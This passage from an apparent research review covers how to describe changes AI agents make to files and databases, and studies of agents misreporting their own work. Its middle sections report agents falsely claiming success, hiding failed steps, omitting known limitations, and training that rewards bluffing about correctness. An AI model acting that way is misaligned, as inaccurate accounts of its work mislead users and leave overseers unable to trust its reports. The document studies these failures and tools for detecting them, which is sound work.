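In one test of Agent-Warden, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate monitoring script, which the agent had not started, later caused the file to be read. Agent-Warden connected that reading to the agent. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent's own framework reports, did not, because the framework had no contact with the monitoring script. The result was the same in all 30 runs for each of Agent-Warden's two versions on two types of processor. Every run used the same prepared scenario, so the results are evidence that the rules work as designed, but not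 that they capture most of what agents do. For example, Agent-Warden doesn't follow network traffic, and it can lose a file's mark when the machine restarts.

The rules also mark too many changes. If a backup program reads one file that the agent wrote and then copies the whole disk, every copy is marked, although nearly all of them have nothing to do with the agent. Cui and colleagues accept this kind of excess to avoid missing real connections. Agent-Warden doesn't interpret the changes, so it shows a reader which ones to consider but not what they mean.

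### Many changed rows in one sentence

Some tasks change thousands of rows in the same way, and the difficulty is then to find one sentence that covers them. He, Meliou and Fariha (2024), in *CHARLES*, compare two versions of a table of employees' bonuses. Seven of the nine bonuses rose, by amounts that seem to follow no pattern. Their system, also named CHARLES, recovers the company's policy as a few conditional rules, such as

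education = PhD → new bonus = 1.05 × old bonus + 1,000

To find them, the program fits a straight line to all the rows, groups the rows by their distance from it, and fits a new line within each group. It tries this with many combinations of columns and gives each resulting summary S a score:

Score(S) = α × Accuracy(S) + (1 − α) × Interpretability(S)

Accuracy depends on how closely the rules reproduce the new values. Summaries are more interpretable when they have fewer rules, simpler conditions and rounder numbers. The user can set α between 0 and 1, and the default is 0.5.

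The two aims conflict even in this small table. He and colleagues contrast the full policy, which takes three rules, with the summary "Everyone receives about 6% increase on last year's bonus." The summary is easier to read, but only one of the nine employees received about 6%. Six received 9% or more, and two received nothing.

An invented example shows why this matters for agents. The shop asks its agent to raise all prices by 10%, and 1,000 prices change. For 990 products, the new price is 1.10 times the old one. For the other ten, the agent misplaced the decimal point, so that a product that used to cost 50.00 euros now costs 5.50 instead of 55.00. A program could describe the result in several ways:

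| Description | New prices it gets right |
|---|---|
| "Prices rose by about 9% on average" | 0 of 1,000 |
| "Prices rose by 10%" | 990 of 1,000 |
| "Prices rose by 10%, except for ten products, whose prices fell by 89%" | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| A list of all the old and new prices | 1,000 of 1,000 |

The first line assumes that every product used to cost 50 euros, which gives a correct average new price of 54.51 euros but doesn't describe any individual product.

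The second description is dangerous because it is nearly right and matches what the employee asked for. Suppose its accuracy is 0.99 and its interpretability is 1. The third description has an accuracy of 1, but it is longer, so suppose its interpretability is 0.8. With α = 0.5, the second description scores 0.995 and the third scores 0.90. The program would rank the third description above the second only if α were above about 0.95. Measuring accuracy in euros, as the distance between predicted and actual prices, hardly helps, because the ten errors add up to only 495 euros, while the intended prices total 55,000 euros.

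CHARLES would rank the exceptions low for two other reasons. It ranks conditions higher when they cover many rows, because a small group explains little of the overall change. And if the ten products have nothing in common, no simple condition selects only them.

The shop can make its description both short and complete by applying the short rule to the old prices and reporting as unexplained changes all rows where the result differs from the recorded price. The employee then reads one sentence and ten exceptions instead of 1,000 prices. The report gets long only if there are many exceptions, in which case the rule was a poor description of the changes.

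Explain-Da-V, a system for explaining how one version of a table became another, already sets aside changes it can't explain. Shraga and Miller (2023) call these changes "idiopathic", a medical word for conditions without a known cause, in *Explaining Dataset Changes for Semantic Data Versioning with Explain-Da-V (Technical Report)*. The system also handles new columns and deleted rows, while CHARLES assumes that only numbers have changed. In one example, someone has added a column to a table of films and deleted the row for *Inception*, the only film whose running time was missing. Explain-Da-V works out that the new column contains the running time divided by 60, and it explains the deletion by the missing value in the row.

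That explanation is plausible, but *Inception* is also the only one of the five films whose title begins with "I", so a rule that deleted such films would have produced the same table. Shraga and Miller acknowledge that nobody can truly recover the intention of the person who made the changes. They aim only to describe accurately how to get from the old table to the new one.

When fewer rows change, more explanations fit the change. The refund of order 1042 changed one customer's store credit from 20.00 to 0.00. The agent could have subtracted 20, multiplied by zero or set the balance to zero, since all three give the same result for this row. If another customer had 35 euros of credit, subtracting 20 would leave 15 euros, while the other two operations would leave nothing. Methods that summarise tables are therefore useful for bulk changes, such as the new prices, but of little use for a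 single refund.

Many refunds together contain a pattern that a program can look for. *Mining domain-specific edit operations from model repositories* (Tinnes, Kehrer and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of engineering diagrams as Kehrer and colleagues. Its system, Ockham, searches the history of a set of diagrams for groups of changes that often occur together. Its premise is that the meaningful operations are the ones that make the list of changes much shorter when they are named. In a large railway project, engineers found the operations it discovered meaningful, and the researchers used them to lift differences between versions.

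In the shop, a search like this would probably find that rows 1 to 6 go together. It would also include row 7 if a bug removed store credit with every refund. But unlike WATSON's vectors, the result is a pattern of changes that people can read. One of the shop's developers could name it "refund", notice the store credit change, and remove that change before anyone used the pattern as a rule.

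## Errors in agents' own reports

Unlike the methods described so far, a language model can describe a one-off change, such as an edit to a supplier's contract, without preparation. But agents also run on language models, and they often describe their own work incorrectly. Getting a language model to describe changes more accurately than agents do requires knowing which errors to look for.

### False claims alongside real work

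Much of the evidence from everyday work comes from developers' complaints. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 20,574 sessions with coding agents and used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying that a failed deployment had succeeded. Between February 2025 and April 2026, objections became rarer, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. The growth isn't statistically significant within editor-based or command-line sessions alone, so it may partly reflect a shift towards the command line, where misreporting is more common.

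Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these annotated misreports. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. They compared each claim with the session's records and were able to classify 339 claims:

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent assured the user that a plugin would start normally, but had only tested it with a mock client. It hung on the user's next attempt. |
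| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent named one audio component as the cause of silence without isolating it. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent placed a fix in a code proposal that had been merged an hour before the fix existed. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

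In 110 claims, the largest category, agents described work as complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, they promised behaviour under conditions the code didn't handle, and in 56 they treated an intermediate result, such as a passing test, as proof that the whole thing worked.

Many of these agents had done real work. In one case, a user wanted changes added to a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to a new branch of the main project, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. In another case, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check result was real, but it was for an older version, and the new one had not started yet.

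Errors like these are hard to notice because most of what the agent did would pass a check. The tests had passed and the service was healthy. The only mistake was inferring from those facts that the user's goal had been met. Similarly, "refund issued" can be wrong even when every row in the shop's database is accurate.

The shares in the table describe errors that users noticed and agents admitted. These could easily exclude an unmentioned side effect like the lost store credit, because users can't object to something they don't know about. To estimate how common errors are, Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 reports and checked their claims, whether or not anyone had complained. Of the 162 reports with at least one false or unsupported claim (the 37.24% mentioned at the start), 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. They don't present this as a rate for coding agents in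 general. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The sampled reports may also contain further errors, because some claims couldn't be settled from the records.

### A definition of unfaithful completion

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define the most serious of these errors formally. Let x be the user's instruction, τ the steps the agent took, and R its final report. The definition compares two judgments:

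- φ_exec(x, τ) is 1 if the steps support the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and 0 otherwise.
- φ_report(x, R) is 1 if the agent states or strongly implies in the report that it completed the task, and 0 otherwise.

A case of "completion unfaithfulness" is one in which

φ_exec(x, τ) < φ_report(x, R)

Since both values are 0 or 1, this means the agent reported success it had not achieved. The definition does not cover the opposite error, finishing a task without reporting it.

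The idea comes from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), which tested 11 agents on tasks with obstacles such as failed downloads and found that all of them sometimes hid failures from the user. That paper calls the behaviour deception, but Xu and colleagues avoid the word because the steps alone don't show intent. Their definition also allows for workarounds. If an agent can't open a file and uses a web page instead, its report is faithful as long as it discloses the substitution.

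If the shop's agent asks for a refund, Stripe rejects the request, and the agent reports that it has refunded the order, the report is unfaithful by this definition. Suppose instead that the agent does request the refund, but also wipes out the customer's 20 euros of credit by mistake and mentions only the refund. If the task was just to refund the order, both judgments are 1 and the report counts as faithful. The report that miscounted the to-do list would also count as faithful, because the agent had created the four required items. "Errors of self-report" therefore has to include wrong details in a report of finished work and changes that the agent leaves out, as well as false claims of completion.

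### False success and confident language

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often agents that fail a task claim to have succeeded. The first dataset came from tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests and a program compares the final state of the system with the correct one. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 attempts. Advani classified each failure by the wording of the agent's last message, and a manual check of 200 messages agreed with the classification in 91.5% of cases.

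In the airline and retail tasks, 45–48% of failures ended with a false claim of success. Across all the tasks, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which often reasoned that an action must have worked instead of checking. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, 3% of failures ended with a false claim. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check, but Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, and the telecom tasks differ from the others in other ways too.

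The second dataset, from AppWorld, covers personal tasks such as payments and shopping. The agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody had to interpret their wording. Of 1,879 failed attempts with a recorded status, the agents marked 1,425 (75.8%) as successes. The models were old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani left out attempts with no status and agent designs that always recorded success. The figure is therefore weak evidence about current agents. In a typical false success, the agent read data repeatedly and changed nothing before recording its status. If the task required a change, an empty net difference would have revealed the error immediately.

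Advani also used five language models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which on tau2-bench is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. No combination of judge and instructions exceeded 0.65 on tau2-bench, even with the full task specification. On AppWorld, the judges received the agent's calls instead of a conversation and had to distinguish false successes from failures that the agent had recorded as failures. The best AUROC there was 0.54.

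On tau2-bench, the judges seem to have relied on how confident the agent sounded. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges' average estimates that a task had failed were 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent's wording suggested success than when it admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's last message.

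A simple classifier that counted words and pairs of words scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. But it had learned from labelled examples which words go with false success, and its score fell below 0.70 when it was moved from airline tasks to retail tasks or back. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better, but these judges made the mistake even though they had the transcript, including the tool outputs.

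### Descriptions of code changes

A pull request normally comes with a written description, which anyone can compare with the recorded file differences. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for 23,247 pull requests by five agents. A program scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of changed code, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. The program flagged 406 pull requests (1.7%) as highly inconsistent, with rates of 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin.

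The true rate is probably higher. In a sample of 600 descriptions that two people labelled by hand, the program caught only 54.8% of the clearly inconsistent ones, though 74.2% of those it flagged were correctly flagged. Even so, the rate is far below the 37% that Yang and colleagues found. Gong and colleagues counted descriptions that were a poor match overall, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any report with at least one unsupported claim. Many of those claims were also about whether the code worked or had reached its destination, which a file difference doesn't show.

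Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions into eight types. In 45.4% of them, the agent described changes it had not made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8%, it gave only generic or unfinished text. Claiming a refund that never happened is an example of the first type, and failing to mention the lost store credit is an example of the second. Omissions are common enough that checking only for false statements would miss many of the inconsistent descriptions.

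A pull request can contain several commits, which are saved sets of changes with a short message each. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents do better than people at describing single commits but slightly worse at describing whole pull requests:

| Comparison | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commit message against a message another model generated from the code change | 0.72 | 0.68 |
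| Pull request description against its commit messages | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The numbers are median similarity scores, with a maximum of 1. They can be compared only across a row, because the rows measure different things. The 0.86 doesn't mean that agents describe pull requests more accurately than commits. The second row doesn't involve the code, so a description that repeats a false commit message would score well. Pham and Ghaleb also found that the length of the commit messages was the best predictor of a good description, and they infer that agents assemble descriptions from the messages instead of considering the change as a whole. If so, agents would tend to miss effects that emerge only from several changes together, such as a refund.

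The difference at the level of pull requests is small, and *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), which compared descriptions directly with the file differences, found that agents' descriptions matched about as well as people's, or slightly better. However, it included only merged pull requests. Gong and colleagues found that developers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others, so many of the worst descriptions would have been excluded. Similarity is also a weak test of truth, because "removed clause 7" and "kept clause 7" have nearly the same words and subject but contradict each other.

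### Four likely causes

It is easier to show that a report is wrong than to explain why. Tang and colleagues' model could not determine a cause for 48.17% of the misreporting episodes. An agent may claim more than its evidence supports, repeat a mistaken belief it formed during the work, lack information, or have been rewarded in training for appearing to succeed. Several of these explanations can apply to the same error.

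**Claims beyond the evidence** are the best-established errors, since anyone with the records can check the claims against them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 recent models to review sets of files and report how they had done it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, it either claimed to have read everything (52.8%) or didn't disclose the gap (27.5%). Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

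The researchers made these tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to all work. The rates do show that agents often claim things their own records contradict, but they don't explain why.

**Mistaken beliefs** probably explain some of the errors, but this is an inference, because a transcript doesn't show what a model believed. One likely example is the agent that uploaded changes to the wrong place. When the user objected, it first tried uploading to a different branch name, and only later discovered that it had been using the wrong copy of the project. It would have had little reason to try another branch name if it had already known it was using the wrong copy.

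Other errors don't fit this explanation. *DecepEval* (2026) put agents under pressure to report success and found that they commonly recognised the true state of the task but overstated completion or withheld constraints. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tested nine models under pressure, also found that agents omitted limitations they knew about. Instructions can also change the error rate without telling the model anything new about the task. Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, tasks that included missing files and unavailable sources. When the prompt encouraged it not to give up, 80.9% of its reports were unfaithful, compared with 33.1% when the prompt asked it to report failures and limitations. More careful checking may explain some of the improvement, but the model evidently could have reported many of these failures under the first prompt too.

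**Training that rewards apparent success** can cause false claims, as experiments have shown. Whether it causes most of the errors in deployed agents is an inference. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to judge whether programs were correct. The answer "correct" always earned a reward b, because the grader didn't check it. The answer "buggy" earned a reward r only if the model supplied an input on which the program really failed. If the model finds such an input with probability p, then on a buggy program the honest answer earns pr on average and the bluff earns b. As a first approximation, honesty should survive training if

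pr / b > 1

For example, with p = 0.7, r = 1 and b = 0.8, bluffing earns more reward. Across seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics, honesty never collapsed in a run above this threshold. Below it, honesty usually collapsed, except in some runs where the model improved quickly enough for honesty to earn more reward. In one set of logic puzzles, the researchers could still read the right answer from a bluffing model's internal activity, so the false answers didn't require a mistaken belief.

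A model can earn a higher score by claiming success, even when the claim is unsupported. Two projects encountered this problem while training models for other purposes. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly asserted that its answers met the grading criteria even when the required explanation was missing, and the judge sometimes gave it high scores. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports "self-praise" by a model that predicts the output of tools. The model added assurances of success, which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. An agent that reports "task complete" to a grader who reads only the report could be rewarded in the same way.

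Further evidence comes from a much larger model, OpenAI's o3. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used versions of o3 from different stages of its training, before any safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about what the grader rewards. The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Training had made the model's choices depend much more on what it had been taught the grader rewards.

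For deployed agents, Tang and colleagues and Smyth and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. Either that training didn't carry over to this kind of task, or rewards are only part of the cause.

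**Missing information** must cause some errors, since an agent can't report a change it has no sign of, but none of these studies measured how many. The closest figure comes from Tang and colleagues, who estimate that agents lost track of earlier context in 4.30% of all the episodes, including those without misreporting. Missing information can't explain most of the misleading file reviews, because the files fitted into each model's context and the agent's own record showed which ones it had opened. It may matter more when an agent delegates work to other agents and relies on their summaries. When Smyth and colleagues required Claude models to delegate, the models completed more reviews, but a larger share of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

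Suppose that in the refund example, the agent calls the shop's refund function, which removes the customer's 20 euros of store credit but returns only "success". Even a perfectly honest agent would leave the removal out of its report, so rewarding honesty wouldn't help. A describing model that receives all seven rows at least has the information it needs to mention the removal.

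## How accurately language models describe recorded changes

The experiments below measured four tasks related to describing change records, rather than that task itself, and a model that is good at one of the four may be bad at another. A direct test would give a model the change records of several hundred tasks, in the same form as the seven refund rows, and have people who know the shop count the false statements and missing effects in its descriptions.

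| Task | What the model receives | What it has to produce | Equivalent for the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a code change | A file difference | A short message | "Requested a refund for order 1042" |
| Finding omissions | A source and an incomplete copy or summary of it | Whatever is missing, or a verdict | Noticing that a description leaves out the store credit |
| Labelling system logs | Recorded events | A category, or links between events | Choosing "refund" from a list of activities |
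| Checking claims | A report and a record of the work | A verdict on each claim | Deciding whether "refunded the order" is true |

Describing code changes comes closest to what the shop needs, because a file difference is a change record. But the shop's employee wants to know about a customer's money, not about the code as a programmer would. None of the experiments scored descriptions of business effects that were written from database rows or system calls.

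### Commit messages and review comments

In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) had language models write commit messages for real code changes from public projects. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and CCT5, a much smaller model built for code changes. They first trained each model further on programmers' own messages. The models also wrote review comments, which are meant to point out a problem with a change. The researchers labelled 268 messages and 264 comments from each model by hand.

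An output counted as a hallucination if it conflicted with the code, made no sense, merely copied the input, or did something other than the task. Hallucinations made up 14.2% to 21.6% of the commit messages and 42.8% to 47.0% of the review comments, which the paper rounds to 20% and 50%. The commit message rate is more relevant to a model that describes changes, because that model has to state what changed but doesn't have to find fault with it.

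The most common error in both tasks was text that conflicted with the code. In one case, a programmer had added support for versions of a protocol below 3, but the generated message described a fix "for protocol version 3". The message included the right feature and number but related them incorrectly. A model describing row 7 of the refund could make the same kind of mistake. "Adjusted the customer's store credit by adding 20.00 euros" would include the right table and amount but describe the opposite of what happened.

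One of the review comments suggests how such errors arise. The change added the value "false" to a function call, but Qwen2.5 recommended passing a parameter that both the old and the new code already passed. Liu and colleagues estimated that familiar names in the surrounding code contributed a lot to the comment and the added "false" very little. Although this is only one example, it is a reason to be careful about giving a model whole rows to describe when only one column has changed.

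The researchers also tried to detect hallucinations automatically, using 26 measures such as the similarity between message and code or a model's confidence in each word. The best single measure had an AUROC of 0.57 for review comments and 0.62 for commit messages, where guessing gives 0.5. Combining measures raised these to 0.69 and 0.75. An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one hallucinated message and one sound one, the detector ranks them in the wrong order a quarter of the time. That might help a reviewer decide which messages to read first, but it isn't accurate enough to tell a user which ones to trust.

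CCT5's review comments shared the most words with human reviewers' comments but also had the highest hallucination rate. This is further evidence that similarity to human-written comments is a weak test of whether a model's comments are true.

These rates are for small models that are now well out of date, and Liu and colleagues left out commercial models because of their cost. Current frontier models probably do better, but we can't tell from these figures by how much. The rates also depend on the annotators' judgment. In a first trial round, the two annotators agreed only somewhat more often than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.30 for commit messages, where 1 is full agreement), and they needed further rounds and discussion to agree on a standard.

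Omissions are a separate problem from hallucinations. The annotators asked whether a message deviated from the code, so a message that accurately described one of three changes and omitted the other two would not have counted as a hallucination. Neither would a description of the refund that is right about rows 1 to 6 but omits row 7.

### Noticing what is missing

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find omissions when they have all the information they need. A model receives an original document and a copy from which a program has deleted about a tenth of the lines, and it must list the missing lines. The documents are poems, number sequences, and diffs from GitHub pull requests.

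The best of the original models averaged an F1 score of 71.2%, but none scored above 40.0% on pull requests. When the researchers inserted extra lines instead of deleting some, the three models they tested scored at least 86.2% on pull requests and over 99% on poems.

Fu and colleagues propose that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of a text as it processes each word. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing to attend to. To test this, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on pull requests rose from 35.7% to 64.9%, and the other two models also improved. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a marker also shows where to look, which would help a human reader too.

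If the explanation is right, change records should make deletions easier for a model to notice, because a file difference includes the deleted clause and row 7 includes the old balance. Fu and colleagues also point out that a simple program could solve their whole benchmark. So someone who wants to know what an agent deleted from a contract should have a program compare the two versions and give the model the result, instead of asking the model to compare them.

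A later test gave quite different results. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about a format for describing experiments, includes a rerun of the benchmark with Claude 4 Sonnet, using both the original prompts and more general ones:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
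| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, original prompts | 98.6% | 100% | 44.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, general prompts | 98.6% | 100% | 23.4% |

Poems and numbers were no longer a problem, but pull request scores were still low because most of the lines Claude 4 Sonnet listed as missing were still there. An average pull request had fewer than 4 missing lines, and the model listed 13 or 26, depending on the prompts. It found 99.9% of the missing lines with the original prompts and 92.6% with the general ones.

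In the first full run, the model often stopped following its instructions on long inputs, and the overall score with the original prompts was 71.3%. The score reached 96.1% only after the researchers split the run into smaller batches, checked the output and repeated the parts that had gone wrong. Claude 4 Sonnet came out in May 2025, so these results don't show how well the models of late 2026 perform.

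Finding an omission in a description is harder than finding a deleted line, because the description uses different words from its source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this with medical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Doctors increasingly use AI "scribes" to draft notes from consultations, and a second language model, called a judge, may compare the note with the transcript. The researchers took accurate notes, removed a fact such as an examination finding from some, and added or altered something in others. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than the intact version, counting ties as half.

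Eight judge designs, all running on the same GPT model, scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, where 0.50 is chance. Two of the designs showed the same pattern when rerun on a Gemini model. These judges would probably catch a description that included an invented refund, but they would usually miss one that left out the store credit.

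Fox and colleagues suggest that the open question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, so they had a model first list the facts in the transcript, then decide whether the note contained each one. One version of this procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the intact ones. The best ordinary judge with a tolerable rate of false alarms flagged 8.3% and 6.5%, respectively. The procedure helps a great deal but still misses nearly two thirds of the incomplete notes. Change records should be easier to work with than a conversation because the seven rows are already a list.

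Even with this procedure, judges missed some omissions. They usually didn't notice that a fact's main statement had been removed if the note also mentioned the fact under another heading. In the refund example, a description might say that the customer "now has no store credit" without saying that the agent removed it. A judge checking for store credit would find it mentioned and miss the omission.

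The ordinary judges in this experiment could not reason before answering, and a model that can reason at length may do better. It is also unclear how much improving the prompt would help. Fox and colleagues got no usable improvement from rewording theirs, but in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), where models had to find missing steps in written chains of reasoning, a prompt based on a list of error types raised detection from 31% to 79% without more false alarms. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, detection reached 90%, but the models also flagged half of the sound chains. The results may differ because a missing step can leave a visible jump in an argument, while a refund description still reads well without row 7.

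A model can also appear to get better at finding omissions by proposing more additions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models on answer keys with either two wrong entries added or two correct entries removed. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter version found 37.5% of the missing entries, but it also proposed an average of more than five additions per key when nothing was missing. The share of omissions a model finds therefore means little without its number of false alarms.

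### Attack categories and event links in system logs

*SmartGuard* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average F1 score of 95.2% for "behavior abstraction" from system logs, though elsewhere the paper gives the average as 95.9% or 96%. The language model's task was to recognise nine kinds of attack, so the score does not measure how accurately it can describe what happened on a computer.

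Their system, SmartGuard, works in four steps:

1. It turns the log into triples, much as WATSON does, but it also records which function inside a program was involved. A function name such as "getReadableDatabase" gives away more than a bare request to read a file.
2. It groups the events by thread, a strand of work within a program, and merges threads that are closely connected.
3. It produces two versions of each group: a short text summary and a list of 128 numbers that represents how the events are connected.
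4. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, receives both and answers either that there was no attack or that there was one of a particular type.

The researchers used logs from a staged exercise that mixed attacks with normal activity. The model's F1 score was about 88% on three kinds of attack that they had left out of the training examples. In that test, the model only had to decide whether there was an attack at all.

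In a test on three of the attacks, leaving out the numbers in step 3 and giving the model only the text lowered the average F1 score from about 95% to 86%. A general-purpose describing model would normally receive only text, but the loss might be smaller because it would be much larger than the models used here, which had 1.3 and 3 billion parameters.

SmartGuard can also explain its verdicts in sentences, which is closer to what a user needs. The researchers give an example, but the F1 scores measure only the categories, not the explanations. The shop could train a similar model to choose among "refund", "cancellation" and "address change". That model could label every refund correctly and never mention a customer's lost credit, because no category exists for it.

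*An End-to-End Framework for Functionality-Embedded Provenance Graph Construction and Threat Interpretation* (Ghosh, Klair and colleagues, 2026) uses language models at an earlier stage. Its system, Auto-Prov, has them write the rules for turning logs into a provenance graph, in which arrows show, for example, which process wrote to which file. Security analysts often build these graphs, but someone normally has to write the rules for each log format and rewrite them when the format changes.

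Auto-Prov sorts the log entries into types and picks a few examples of each. GPT-4o summarises each example and identifies the files, processes or addresses involved and which acted on which. A smaller model, LLaMA-3, then writes text patterns that extract the same information, and an ordinary program applies them to the rest of the log. This keeps the cost down, since a large model could not process millions of entries a day. It also makes errors easier to find, because a bad pattern fails the same way every time and an engineer can discover it by checking a few entries of each type.

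GPT-4o sometimes reversed an arrow, which would turn "the agent read the customer's record" into something like "the customer's record changed the agent". Auto-Prov therefore queries the model seven times and takes the majority answer. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. But if misleading wording in a log entry lowers each answer's chance to 40%, the majority will be right 29% of the time. Voting therefore reduces random errors, but it makes a wrong result more likely when the model consistently misreads an entry. The same would apply if a shop asked a model for seven descriptions and kept the most common one.

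A model may also make errors by recognising a well-known program's name and describing what that program usually does, rather than what it did this time. Auto-Prov can't fully prevent this, but it helps with unfamiliar programs by comparing their activity with that of known programs and giving the describing model a label such as "document editor". LLaMA-3 then summarises each suspected attack from the arrows in chronological order.

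Ghosh and colleagues report that four existing attack detectors consistently worked better with Auto-Prov's graphs than with graphs from hand-written rules. This is only indirect evidence that the graphs are accurate, because a detector can improve even if some arrows point the wrong way. Like SmartGuard, Auto-Prov is designed to explain attacks. An attack summary can be useful if it sends an analyst to the right part of the log, but a sentence telling a customer about a refund has to be correct by itself.

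### Checking claims with FaithDetector

The best results with a recent model come from checking claims that an agent has already made. Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in over a third of coding agents' reports, then used the same annotated reports to test FaithDetector, an automatic checker that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model receives the complete report, along with the agent's conversation and tool records up to that point. It picks out the claims that the records could confirm or refute, checks each one against them, and returns a verdict with its evidence. Its instructions draw on the kinds of misreporting that the researchers had found earlier.

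For comparison, GPT-6 Astra received the same material with a plain prompt: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for unfaithful claims and one for faithful ones. It makes both methods look rather good because most claims were faithful and both methods seldom flagged those. The percentages imply that 484 claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught 421 of these, missed 63 and wrongly flagged 42 faithful claims. The plain prompt caught 289, missed 195 and wrongly flagged 78. A team using FaithDetector on reports like these would miss an unfaithful claim in roughly one of every six or seven reports,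 compared with nearly one in two for the plain prompt.

Much of the difference may come from going through the claims one by one, as in Fox and colleagues' procedure for medical notes. A model given the plain prompt can mention the two or three worst problems and stop. But Yang and colleagues compared the two methods without testing their parts separately, so the gain could also come from telling the model which kinds of error to expect.

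Each method made at least one mistake. In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the saved code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught this error. The plain prompt missed it, perhaps because the two features do much the same job.

FaithDetector's mistake was to flag a claim that the command "npm install" had generated a file called package-lock.json. The records showed that the file had not existed before and that the command had succeeded. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never checked that the file was there. This standard is stricter than the annotators' but defensible, since inferring that the file exists requires knowing how npm behaves. That knowledge is context, just as knowing what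 the shop's refund function does is context. A shop might well prefer the stricter standard for refunds and the looser one for routine files.

FaithDetector and the annotators may sometimes agree because they make the same mistakes. The researchers who wrote the labels also designed FaithDetector, and they acknowledge this risk. They also left out claims they could not settle from the records, so the test contains fewer of the hardest cases than real work would.

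FaithDetector also relied on the agent's trajectory, not on independent system records. A trajectory contains real evidence, such as test output, but only what the tools returned to the agent. If the shop's refund function removed the 20 euros of store credit but returned only "success", FaithDetector would probably accept the agent's claim to have refunded order 1042. It would have no record of the lost credit and no claim about it to check.

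## Whether a describing model repeats the errors of self-report

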